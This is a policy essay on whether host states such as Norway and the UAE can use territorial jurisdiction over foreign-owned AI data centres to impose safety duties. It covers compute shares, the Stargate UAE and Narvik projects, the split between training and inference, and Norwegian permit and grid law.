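# Host-state jurisdiction over foreign-owned AI data centres as a basis for an AI agreement

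## Host states, foreign owners and territorial jurisdiction

Host-state jurisdiction is a country's legal authority over property and activity on its territory, including property that foreigners own. It has become a practical question for AI because American companies and their partners now build or rent large data centres abroad, including Stargate UAE and the Narvik site first announced as Stargate Norway. The host state, where the site is located, may have no leading AI company of its own, but it controls the land, the power connection and the police. Some writers on AI governance think this control is enough to impose safety duties on the training and running of advanced AI, and that several hosts acting under one agreement could make those duties hard to avoid. Sceptics answer that the chips, companies and models remain American, and that the host has little more power than a landlord.

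Most of these countries are middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with enough economic or diplomatic weight to influence international rules.

### Data centres, compute and models

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses specialised chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. Compute is the processing capacity they supply. People measure it in chips, megawatts of electricity, or arithmetic operations called floating-point operations (FLOP).

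OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows how the three counts relate. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the site at an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of AI computing capacity. If each chip completed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a round figure for illustration, the whole site would perform 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ operations in 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), or roughly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Such totals can help a regulator identify the largest projects, but they are rough. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a chip that excels at one kind of task may do much worse at another.

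Chips and other IT equipment account for about 80 percent of the cost of building a current AI data centre, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. The building, electrical systems, cooling and generators make up the rest. Most of the money therefore goes on hardware that the host country does not make.

Companies use compute mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model. Chips process a large body of data and adjust millions or billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs improve. Frontier training produces one of the most capable models of its time. Inference is running a finished model, whether to answer users or to do research. The difference matters legally because the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A company can train a model in one country, send the weights over a network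 and run the model in another. The state that hosted the training then has no control over the model except where the company also runs it in that state's territory.

### The parties to a site

At least six parties are involved in a data centre, and each may come from a different country, even though a newspaper may call the centre "American" or "Norwegian".

| Party | Part in the site | What it can do |
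|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Owns the ground | Set the terms of the lease or sale |
| Builder | Puts up the halls, power and cooling | Little, once the site is running |
| Operator | Runs the data centre or sells cloud services from it | See who rents what, and cut a customer off |
| Tenant (in industry reports, "offtaker") | Rents the capacity | Decide which jobs run on the chips |
| Chip supplier | Sells the chips and their replacements | Withhold new chips |
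| Model developer | Trains the model and holds its weights | Change, test or withdraw the model |

One company can fill several of these rows. Google designs its own AI chips, operates data centres and trains models in them. Elsewhere, different companies fill these roles, and a researcher has to decide which role determines a site's nationality. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) faced that problem in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, when they catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. They recorded operators, funders, builders and hardware suppliers separately, and counted a company as an operator only if it ran the centre or provided cloud services from it. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, use a simpler division into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres,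 and the nationality of the firms whose chips power them. Under that scheme, a single site can be Norwegian by location, British by ownership and American by hardware.

The operator stands between governments and the developers who rent from it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed four regulatory roles for compute providers: securing AI systems, keeping records for policymakers, verifying what customers are doing, and acting against those who break the rules. The proposal used an American executive order as its case study, but nothing in it is specific to the United States, and a host state could ask the same services of an operator on its territory.

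### Who may regulate a data centre

Jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules (prescribe), decide cases in its courts (adjudicate), and have its officials inspect or seize property, arrest people or close sites (enforce). The two grounds for claiming it that matter most here are territory and nationality. Territorial jurisdiction covers what happens on a state's soil, whoever does it. Nationality jurisdiction covers a state's own citizens and companies, including what they do abroad. The home state is the country of the company that owns the data centre.

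According to the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), a paper in the yearbook of its International Law Commission, states once confined themselves mainly to regulating persons, property and acts within their borders. They now regulate conduct abroad far more often, partly because multinational companies have multiplied.

Governments have said explicitly that territorial jurisdiction extends to computers. A United Nations group of governmental experts agreed by consensus in May 2021 that states exercise jurisdiction over the information and communications infrastructure in their territory by, among other means, setting policy and law. Their report was about protecting infrastructure from cyber attack, and it did not address whether a host may regulate what a paying customer computes. Norway stated the principle more broadly in its *Norwegian Positions on Selected Questions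 of International Law Relating to Cyberspace* (2021). It said that a state has the exclusive right to exercise jurisdiction within its territory, including over information systems there, and that its sovereignty covers private as well as government infrastructure. Denmark likewise takes internal sovereignty to cover all persons, entities and objects within a state's territory. Both governments were setting out their views on cyber operations between states, but their wording is easily broad enough to cover a rented GPU cluster.

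Norway's use of the word "exclusive" should be read carefully, since it might suggest that no other state may regulate the site at all. The law on that point dates back to a case about a shipping accident.

On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, which sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and the Turkish captain. A criminal court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France objected that only the country whose flag a ship flies may try the ship's officers for a collision on the high seas, and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

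France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute as long as no rule forbade it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state cannot enforce its law on another state's soil, by any means, unless a rule of international law allows it. But the Court left states "a wide measure of discretion" to make laws and try cases at home concerning persons, property and acts abroad, limited only by specific prohibitions. It found no rule that barred Turkey from prosecuting Demons. It added that Turkey could rely on the territorial principle, because the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the law treated as Turkish territory.

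Turkey could arrest and try Demons because the *Lotus* had arrived in Constantinople. If the ship had turned back to France, Turkish police could not lawfully have arrested him there without French consent.

The judges in the *Lotus* case divided equally, and the President's casting vote decided it. Lawyers have argued ever since about how much discretion a state has to legislate for events abroad. The Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential American summary on which Richardson and colleagues rely, is more cautious and lists the recognised grounds on which a state may claim jurisdiction. A host state does not need to resolve this dispute to claim jurisdiction over a data centre within its borders, because territory is a valid ground on either view.

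### Two valid laws, one set of inspectors

If an American cloud company operates a data centre in Norway and rents it to an American developer, Norway may require a safety evaluation before any very large training run there, because the run happens on Norwegian territory. The United States may also require the operator to report the run to the US government, because the operator is American. Neither law displaces the other, so the company obeys both if they are compatible. If Norway demands records that American law forbids the company to disclose, no general rule of international law determines which law prevails, and the company must choose which country's penalties to face. The Permanent Court of International Justice noted in 1927 that states had spent years preparing conventions to remove such conflicts.

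Norwegian officials, acting under Norwegian law, can enter the data centre, examine the machines and shut them down. American officials need Norway's consent to do any of this. Other states may write rules that apply to the site, but the host's jurisdiction is exclusive in that only the host may send inspectors without another state's consent.

The US government can instead give orders to the parent company at home, under threat of domestic penalties, and leave the company to carry them out through its own systems. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 works this way. As Lehdonvirta and colleagues explain, it allows American law enforcement agencies to issue warrants for data that American companies hold, wherever the data centre is. If the operator manages the data centre remotely, this route may get results faster than sending an inspector.

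The law is less settled on whether a state may itself access computers in another state over a network. Under the Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, the lawfulness of an intrusion depends mainly on its effects. *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace* reports that most of these experts would not treat merely installing malicious code in a foreign system as unlawful. The chapter defends the older view that a state may forbid any official act by another state on its territory. The dispute matters for secret checks of a data centre from abroad, but open inspection with the host state's agreement is lawful on both views.

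Other countries may also have a claim to jurisdiction, including those whose residents' data the site holds. Richardson and colleagues distinguish having a claim to jurisdiction from having control. Whether a government can compel access to data or restrict the use of compute depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

Territorial authority also brings a duty. Norway accepts that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that cause significant harm to the rights of other states, and that it may be responsible if it should have known of a harmful cyber operation and failed to take adequate measures. The duty applies whether the person responsible is in the country or using its infrastructure remotely. A host that learned a customer was using a local data centre to attack a neighbour's power grid would therefore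 have to take reasonable steps to stop the attack. This gives hosts a legitimate reason to want to know who is renting their chips, but it does not oblige them to supervise AI development. The duty covers harmful acts, and an ordinary training run causes no harm while it is under way. Norway also holds that states have no general duty to monitor all cyber activity on their territory.

### The proposal to govern AI through its hosts

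Lehdonvirta and colleagues made an early case for using this authority on AI. They called territorial jurisdiction "the most enforceable form of jurisdiction", and small states have it as fully as large ones. It could therefore help governments that have neither the developers of the United States nor the market of the European Union. They suggested that when a developer sends its model to a local data centre for training, the host could insist that auditors certify the algorithms and data sets against its own rules before the run begins. That could affect what reaches the world market. Their census of cloud providers dates from October 2023, and the locations of data centres have changed a great deal since. But the distinction they drew from it still holds between countries that host training, which can intervene in the making of models, and countries that host only inference, which can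 decide which finished models run locally.

Models are created in the data centres where they are trained as well as in their developers' offices. If an American developer trains a model in Norway, the point of model creation is on Norwegian territory even though the developer is based elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer "and so cannot regulate at the point of model creation", which leaves it with influence over how companies deploy their models and what they must demonstrate about them. That inference holds only if models are created solely where their developers have their offices.

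Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that countries that host compute can tax it, control access to it and regulate its use. A host government can require cloud providers to take local partners, enforce rules on where data must stay and press for the transfer of know-how. Hosts have this leverage, they argue, because a company that has sunk capital into a country is easier to regulate, inspect and bargain with than one that serves it from another continent. They expect the home countries of the leading developers to have the first claim on setting the rules, but think hosts will still have a substantial say over which safety evaluations developers must carry out and which uses of AI to permit.

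The paper argues for this influence but does not measure it. Its quantitative part models the financial returns on a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, and it offers no case in which a host changed how a developer trained or tested a model. The paper also advocates a coalition of democracies under American leadership, which differs from the host-state proposal. Allies that joined would gain a voice in AI governance, among other benefits. The paper warns governments against extraterritorial regulation with sweeping compliance burdens. A host that has influence with US approval may have much less of it when the US government objects.

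Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves raise the main caveat, which is that a data centre Microsoft builds in Kenya, or OpenAI's cloud partners build in the United Kingdom, remains largely foreign-operated. The host "does not automatically control the models trained there". It depends on foreign suppliers for chips and networking equipment, and any model running on the site will fall behind unless the provider keeps updating it. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI sell to governments under the name of AI sovereignty. These offerings can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but they often only change how a country depends on the seller.

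Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a bloc of host states to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. They suggest that such a bloc could do real harm with even a single-digit share of the world's AI compute, provided that it could credibly take that share offline. Credibility matters greatly because the starting shares are small. By their figures, the United States hosted around 75 percent of high-performance AI compute in 2025 and China 14 percent, which leaves about 11 percent for all other countries together. Richardson and colleagues cite a lower American share, 54 percent, for compute capacity as a whole. The comparison with oil is also imperfect. An exporting state owns or licenses the oil in its ground, which does not deteriorate if left there, whereas foreign-owned chips belong to someone else and lose value every year. In some host states, including the United Arab Emirates, replacing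 the chips also requires an American export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled good to a given recipient abroad. A host that switched off a data centre would hurt the tenant at once, and might soon reduce its own chances of getting new chips.

The full proposal rests on four claims. A single host acting alone needs the first three, and an agreement among hosts needs them all.

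1. **Important AI work moves abroad.** If companies keep frontier training in the United States and use foreign sites for routine inference, a host can regulate the use of finished models on its territory but not their making.
2. **The host has legal power over that work.** International law allows a state to regulate a foreign-owned data centre on its soil. Its officials still need a domestic statute or permit to act under, and the state may have signed away some of its freedom in contracts and treaties.
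3. **The host can make its conditions stick.** Its inspectors must be able to find out what is running on the chips. The company must also prefer compliance to leaving, and the United States must be unable or unwilling to overrule the host through its hold on chips and companies.
4. **Several hosts together cover enough compute that companies comply.** For this the group's share of today's chips matters less than whether companies could find the same power and building sites, in time, in countries outside the agreement.

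## Where overseas AI compute is being built and what it is used for

Host states can regulate the making of AI models only if companies make some of them abroad. American companies have announced very large overseas sites since 2025, but years can pass between an announcement and a working data centre, and owners, tenants and plans change. The best-known projects, in Abu Dhabi and Narvik, have both changed a good deal since launch. Both look more like sites for inference than for frontier training, although Abu Dhabi could eventually become large enough for either.

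### AI compute by country

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute by most estimates, and its share seems to be rising. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the European Union had less than 5 percent in 2025. Such estimates usually come from lists of known clusters, which are groups of AI chips that can work on one task. In May 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks compute, found that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the GPU clusters on its list, and China had 15 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because China's computing infrastructure is opaque and the list leaves much of it out.

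Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, uses another method, which is to track chip shipments. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, one of the last steps in their manufacture, so customs records show where they go next. It estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries.

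The American share of new AI compute was 78 percent in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study. If China's share stayed near 10 percent, all other countries together received about 12 percent. China has a larger share when chips are simply counted, about 18 percent of the world total, but it depends heavily on weaker chips.

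A host state's import records can overstate how many servers it has, because some may have left without being recorded as exports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

Most AI compute is also outside the largest data centres. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports on Epoch's list of more than 60 very large data centres that were running or under construction in July 2026. These sites account for roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, and only three of them are in China. A host state that regulated only sites of this size would therefore miss many chips.

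Europe has very little AI compute by comparison. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all its major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one cluster Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. They found no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which counts announced and known sites of 10 megawatts or more, projects that Europe will reach around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

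The same forecast puts Europe at almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with 37 percent of it in France and 9 percent each in Norway and Germany. Norway's share would then be nearly 1.9 gigawatts, as much as OpenAI used worldwide in 2025. But the forecast assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced, and the history of Narvik gives some reason to doubt that they will.

The location of AI chips is also a poor guide to who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the 2025 paper behind Epoch's cluster list, notes that customers use many of these systems remotely through cloud services. Its data therefore do not show how much of the compute in Finland, for example, serves Finns. Ownership is more concentrated than location suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the compute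 outside the United States must belong to these five or to companies that rent to them.

### Stargate UAE

In Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of plans for a ten-square-mile, 5-gigawatt AI campus. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would be the largest outside the United States, and work was starting on the first gigawatt. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The two governments reserved the compute for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other cloud providers they approved.

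The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster on which G42 is working with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the deal behind the project gave the UAE access to Nvidia chips and other American technology. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

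Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Any Emirati regulator of the campus would therefore be supervising a company controlled by a senior member of its own government. That could make inspection easier, since the state would probably not need a court order to find out what is in G42's buildings. Sheikh Tahnoun's control of G42 also gives the government a commercial reason to keep the campus's American tenants happy.

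The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, upset these plans. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, power interruptions and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

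In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of the site. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war.

By September the Emirati authorities were revising the design. Four of Reuters' six sources said a network of data centres across the country would probably replace the single campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground construction, and putting the most sensitive facilities inside mountains in the north and north-east. The first phase would go ahead with some added protection. Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan, and G42 told the agency work was progressing as planned.

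Spreading chips across many sites would complicate training more than answering user queries. The chips in a training run exchange results throughout the run, which is easiest when they are close together, whereas separate sites can answer queries independently. Developers can link several data centres for one run, but the connections between them must be very fast. Inspectors would also have more sites to visit if the chips were dispersed.

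*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete. That is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the campus that the two presidents unveiled. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about the same capacity a year earlier. The same developer was about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate. A finished building may still lack chips, its most expensive contents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that chips typically arrive at the end of construction.

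### Narvik and the British sites

In July 2025 OpenAI presented a data centre in Narvik, a Norwegian Arctic port with abundant hydropower and a cool climate, as its first European project under the Stargate name. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a planned capacity of 230 megawatts, a hope of adding another 290, and a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. The cloud company Nscale would design and build the site. Nscale and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, each expected to own half. OpenAI would be one of the first tenants, with an option to take more capacity later.

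Narvik's ownership changed first. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that in March 2026 Aker and Nscale announced they would fold their joint venture into Nscale, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder. By October Aker held around 20 percent of Nscale. Narvik therefore passed from a half-Norwegian venture to a foreign company with a large Norwegian shareholder, but Norway's territorial jurisdiction did not change.

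In April, Microsoft replaced OpenAI as the tenant at Narvik, agreeing to rent 30,000 more of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips there on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had negotiated with Nscale but never concluded a contract. It told journalists that it was still going ahead in Norway and would get compute there from Microsoft. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* explains that OpenAI had already promised to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and that using Norwegian capacity under that contract was cheaper.

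Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reported in September that the builder Hent now had contracts for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts. Work had begun, and Hent expected to finish in 2027. The new chips that Microsoft ordered in April also start service in 2027, so the project is behind the July 2025 timetable.

Microsoft is Nscale's tenant at Narvik. OpenAI is a prospective customer of Microsoft, which may serve it from Narvik or elsewhere. Fenstad's article still calls OpenAI the customer at Narvik, but the accounts from April are closer to the deal and match what OpenAI said.

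This arrangement puts Microsoft between the Norwegian authorities and the model developer. A Norwegian rule that applied to "the tenant" would bind Microsoft but not OpenAI, which could train or run a model at the site without any contract with the building's owner. Nscale may not know which of Microsoft's customers is using a given chip. To reach the developer, Norway would have to extend its rules through each contract to whoever uses the chips, or make Microsoft responsible for its customers' use.

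Events in Britain add to the confusion because Nscale is involved there too. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, citing energy prices and the regulatory environment. Bloomberg then reported that Google would rent the capacity OpenAI had left free.

Microsoft's later withdrawals from Nscale projects have not affected Narvik. In October it pulled out as the main customer of Nscale's planned data centre in Essex, which cannot get grid power before the 2030s (Røise, 2026, *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale*). Nscale said the problem had no effect on its other contracts. In November Microsoft declined an option to more than double its contract at an Nscale site in Texas. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) reported that decision and still described Narvik as a collaboration with Microsoft.

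### Training or inference

No public evidence shows that a leading American developer has carried out a frontier training run at Narvik or in Abu Dhabi. The relevant capacity at both sites is too new for that. The first Abu Dhabi buildings were not complete until December 2026, and the buildings and chips that Narvik gained in 2026 are due to enter service in 2027.

The sponsors' own plans also suggest that the data centres will be used for inference, because they emphasise serving nearby users, and proximity to users hardly matters for training. The U.S. Department of Commerce said that American companies could use the Abu Dhabi campus to offer fast services to the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced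 models. At Narvik, OpenAI promised priority access for Norwegian start-ups and researchers and offered surplus capacity to users in Britain and northern Europe. Microsoft likewise spoke of serving its customers in Europe.

Marketing is weak evidence, however, since a government is more likely to welcome a data centre that serves its citizens than one that trains a model for sale elsewhere. The location of the developers' existing compute is better. Two of the five best-equipped developers have large, well-documented sites, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) places both in the United States:

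- Anthropic had the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips on Amazon's campus in Indiana at the end of 2025. (Epoch counts in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.)
- xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee.

The Memphis figure covers most of xAI's compute, which Epoch puts at 615,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic's total has a median estimate of 1.19 million, and the Indiana figure covers only about two-fifths of it. Anthropic rents the rest from Amazon and Google at other sites, some of which could be abroad. Google also trains on data centres it owns and does not have to disclose which ones. The evidence therefore suggests that frontier training remains concentrated in the United States, but it does not rule out all or part of a training run taking place in another country.

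The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi would supply about 180,000 H100-equivalents, and the full gigawatt about 0.9 million, if the site matched OpenAI's average computing power per gigawatt at the end of 2025. OpenAI then had 1.9 gigawatts supplying about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.9 million per gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Newer chips would raise both estimates for Abu Dhabi.

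For comparison, xAI was expanding its larger Memphis site, Colossus 2, towards 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch also estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. So the two finished buildings could probably train a model of that generation but would be small for training a leading model of 2026. A complete Stargate UAE would be in the right range if its tenants could use the whole cluster for one job.

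How the industry divides its compute between training and inference also matters, because a company short of capacity at home has to decide what to move. Brookings collects three published estimates, which disagree. The International Energy Agency concluded in 2026 that AI energy use had already "shifted decisively from training to inference". The consulting firm McKinsey projected in December 2025 that inference would overtake training only from 2027. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI judged in August 2025 that the trend was unclear, since rising demand might also encourage developers to train larger models.

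Figures for a single developer are more useful than industry totals, which include much ordinary business computing. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other companies run open-weight models, which anyone may download, and recommendation systems for advertisements and social media. Much of the compute outside the United States may be used for such purposes.

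In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference for its users and half for research and development, which had taken the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI found that most of the 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and a smaller part to final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. A developer in that position could move much of its inference abroad and still have ample capacity in the United States for every final run. This is a serious problem for the host-state proposal, which depends on some training taking place in host states.

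A country that hosts inference may still host part of the development process. Brookings lists inference for research as one activity of a facility that develops frontier models. Reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, also involves a good deal of inference, because the model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. In principle, a company can produce the attempts in Norway and adjust the weights in Texas. A Norwegian law that covered only "training" might then miss the work done in Norway, depending on how it defined the word.

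### Pressures to build outside the United States

The strongest reason to expect more work abroad is how fast developers are growing. OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, as in Epoch's illustration, the company must add about 10 gigawatts in two years, twice the capacity originally planned for the entire Abu Dhabi campus. Other developers want similar amounts and compete for the same grid connections, transformers and electricians.

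In some parts of the United States, large data centres can wait years for a grid connection. Brookings also cites slow permits, environmental reviews and shortages of equipment and skilled labour as obstacles. Many companies now avoid the wait for the grid by building their own power plants beside their data centres, and they do so faster in the United States than in most other large economies. But these plants need gas turbines, which are also in short supply.

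The United States is one of the quickest places to build data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the typical time from project approval to running chips is 24 months there, compared with 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Of the ten countries they studied, only the UAE was faster, at about 22 months, and that estimate doesn't account for the war. In their financial model, however, one extra year of delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

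Local opposition could cause delays of that length. Residents object to how much electricity and water data centres use and how few jobs they bring. Several counties already have moratoriums on new construction, and in some states legislators of both parties have advanced statewide ones. According to Brookings, some governors are also turning to new taxes on data centres' energy use.

A county moratorium stops construction only in that county, so a company can try the next county or another state long before it needs to build abroad. Statewide moratoriums would leave companies fewer alternatives within the US, especially if states such as Texas, which now approve projects quickly, adopted them.

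Nscale's own investments suggest that the United States still strongly attracts AI data centres, even though Norway has cheap hydropower. The company is putting up 100 megawatts of data-centre buildings in Narvik, but it is also developing a giant site in West Virginia with its own gas-fired power plant. Fenstad reports that a large technology company has agreed to pay $45 billion over six years for capacity there, and Bloomberg understands that the customer is Anthropic. The contract is more than seven times the size of Microsoft's original $6.2 billion commitment at Narvik.

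Cheap electricity is only a modest attraction, because chips make up most of the cost of AI compute and sell at similar prices everywhere. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, modelled trade in AI compute among 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent. Small differences in regulation, finance or trust can cancel an advantage of that size. Buyers look for stable rules, reliable power contracts and a host government on good terms with their own. Gulf states also have sovereign wealth funds that invest directly in AI companies and infrastructure, but the war has weakened their claim to be a safe place for expensive machines.

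These pressures affect training differently from inference. A training run need not be near its users, so it can go wherever power is available soonest, including a remote site abroad, or stay in the United States while inference moves closer to foreign customers. Security is a reason to keep training in the United States. A site that develops frontier models holds unreleased weights and research secrets, and Brookings warns that foreign intelligence services could steal them or that a host government could use the site as leverage in a dispute. American officials also control chip exports, so they can discourage a foreign training site before anyone builds it.

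The United States accounted for 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, above its average of 72 percent since 2022. But most of those chips went into buildings that companies had approved around 2024, given that construction typically takes two years. If the 2026 moratoriums lead companies to build abroad instead, the shift would appear in the compute figures only from about 2028, though it would appear sooner in foreign permit applications and power contracts.

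## Domestic laws and permits through which a host could impose safety duties

A company that builds a data centre abroad may need the host's approval to invest, and it will need the host's cooperation to obtain land and electricity, register, import its chips and, later, get more power to expand. A government could try to attach AI safety conditions at any of these points, but each permit comes from a law with its own purpose, and few of those laws concern AI.

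Norway can already find out a lot about who uses its data centres, but it would need a new statute to make safety tests a condition of training. The EU imposes detailed duties on AI developers, but these depend almost entirely on where developers release a model rather than where they train it. The UAE's rulers could impose conditions fastest, but the company building the campus has close ties to them.

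Two rules of Norwegian public law limit what the authorities can require through a permit. Under Article 113 of the Constitution, they need a basis in law before they interfere with a person or company. An authority that may grant or refuse a permit may attach conditions, but these must be relevant to the purpose of the statute and proportionate. A municipality can therefore require a noise barrier around a data centre's cooling fans, but it can't use the same building permit to demand a test of whether a model helps people make weapons.

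### Investment, land and electricity in Norway

Investment screening comes first, where it applies. In the EU, according to Clifford Chance's *Strategic AI infrastructure* (2025), investing in AI infrastructure usually triggers a mandatory filing, and the deal cannot close until the government clears it. In some member states, a stake of 10 percent or less is enough to trigger a filing.

Norway's regime is narrower. An investor must notify the authorities when it acquires about a third or more of an undertaking subject to the Security Act, or otherwise gains significant influence over one (Sætermo, *Doing Business In... 2026*, 2026). A foreign company that builds on an empty site through a new subsidiary acquires no existing undertaking, so this rule may not apply. When Aker and Nscale moved their Narvik venture into Nscale in March 2026, they would have had to notify the authorities only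 if the venture was already subject to the Act.

The Norwegian government has been working on a general Investment Control Act. In *Update on coming changes to Norwegian FDI rules and regimes*, the law firm BAHR expected a consultation paper in spring 2026. The EU adopted a revised screening regulation in June 2026, but Wiersholm's *Navigating the new EU FDI Screening Regulation in Norwegian M&A* points out that it does not bind Norway directly. Even a broad screening law would suit AI safety poorly, because officials screen an owner at the time of a deal, and a data centre's tenants and the jobs they run can change many times afterwards.

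BAHR's *Norway and Data centres* explains that municipalities approve sites under the Planning and Building Act and that no national body coordinates them. A municipality can stop a project by refusing land-use permission, but it has neither the legal basis nor the staff to supervise AI training. Attaching safety conditions to that permission would require a new statute, which would sensibly make a national agency responsible for supervision.

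Electricity is the scarcest of the things that Norway has to offer. Figures from Statnett, the state-owned grid operator, which Tveitdal (2026), in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*, reproduces, show how scarce:

| Data centres in Norway, November 2026 | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Connected and running | 800 |
| Reserved for centres not yet built | 4,200 |
| In the formal queue | 9,100 |
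| Norway's peak electricity use, for comparison | about 25,000 |

On 9 November 2026 Statnett stopped reserving grid capacity for new data centres, until 1 August 2027 at the latest. It also paused applications for technical approval and pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026). Sævold (2026) reported in *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* that only 6 of the 24 reservations due before August may proceed as normal.

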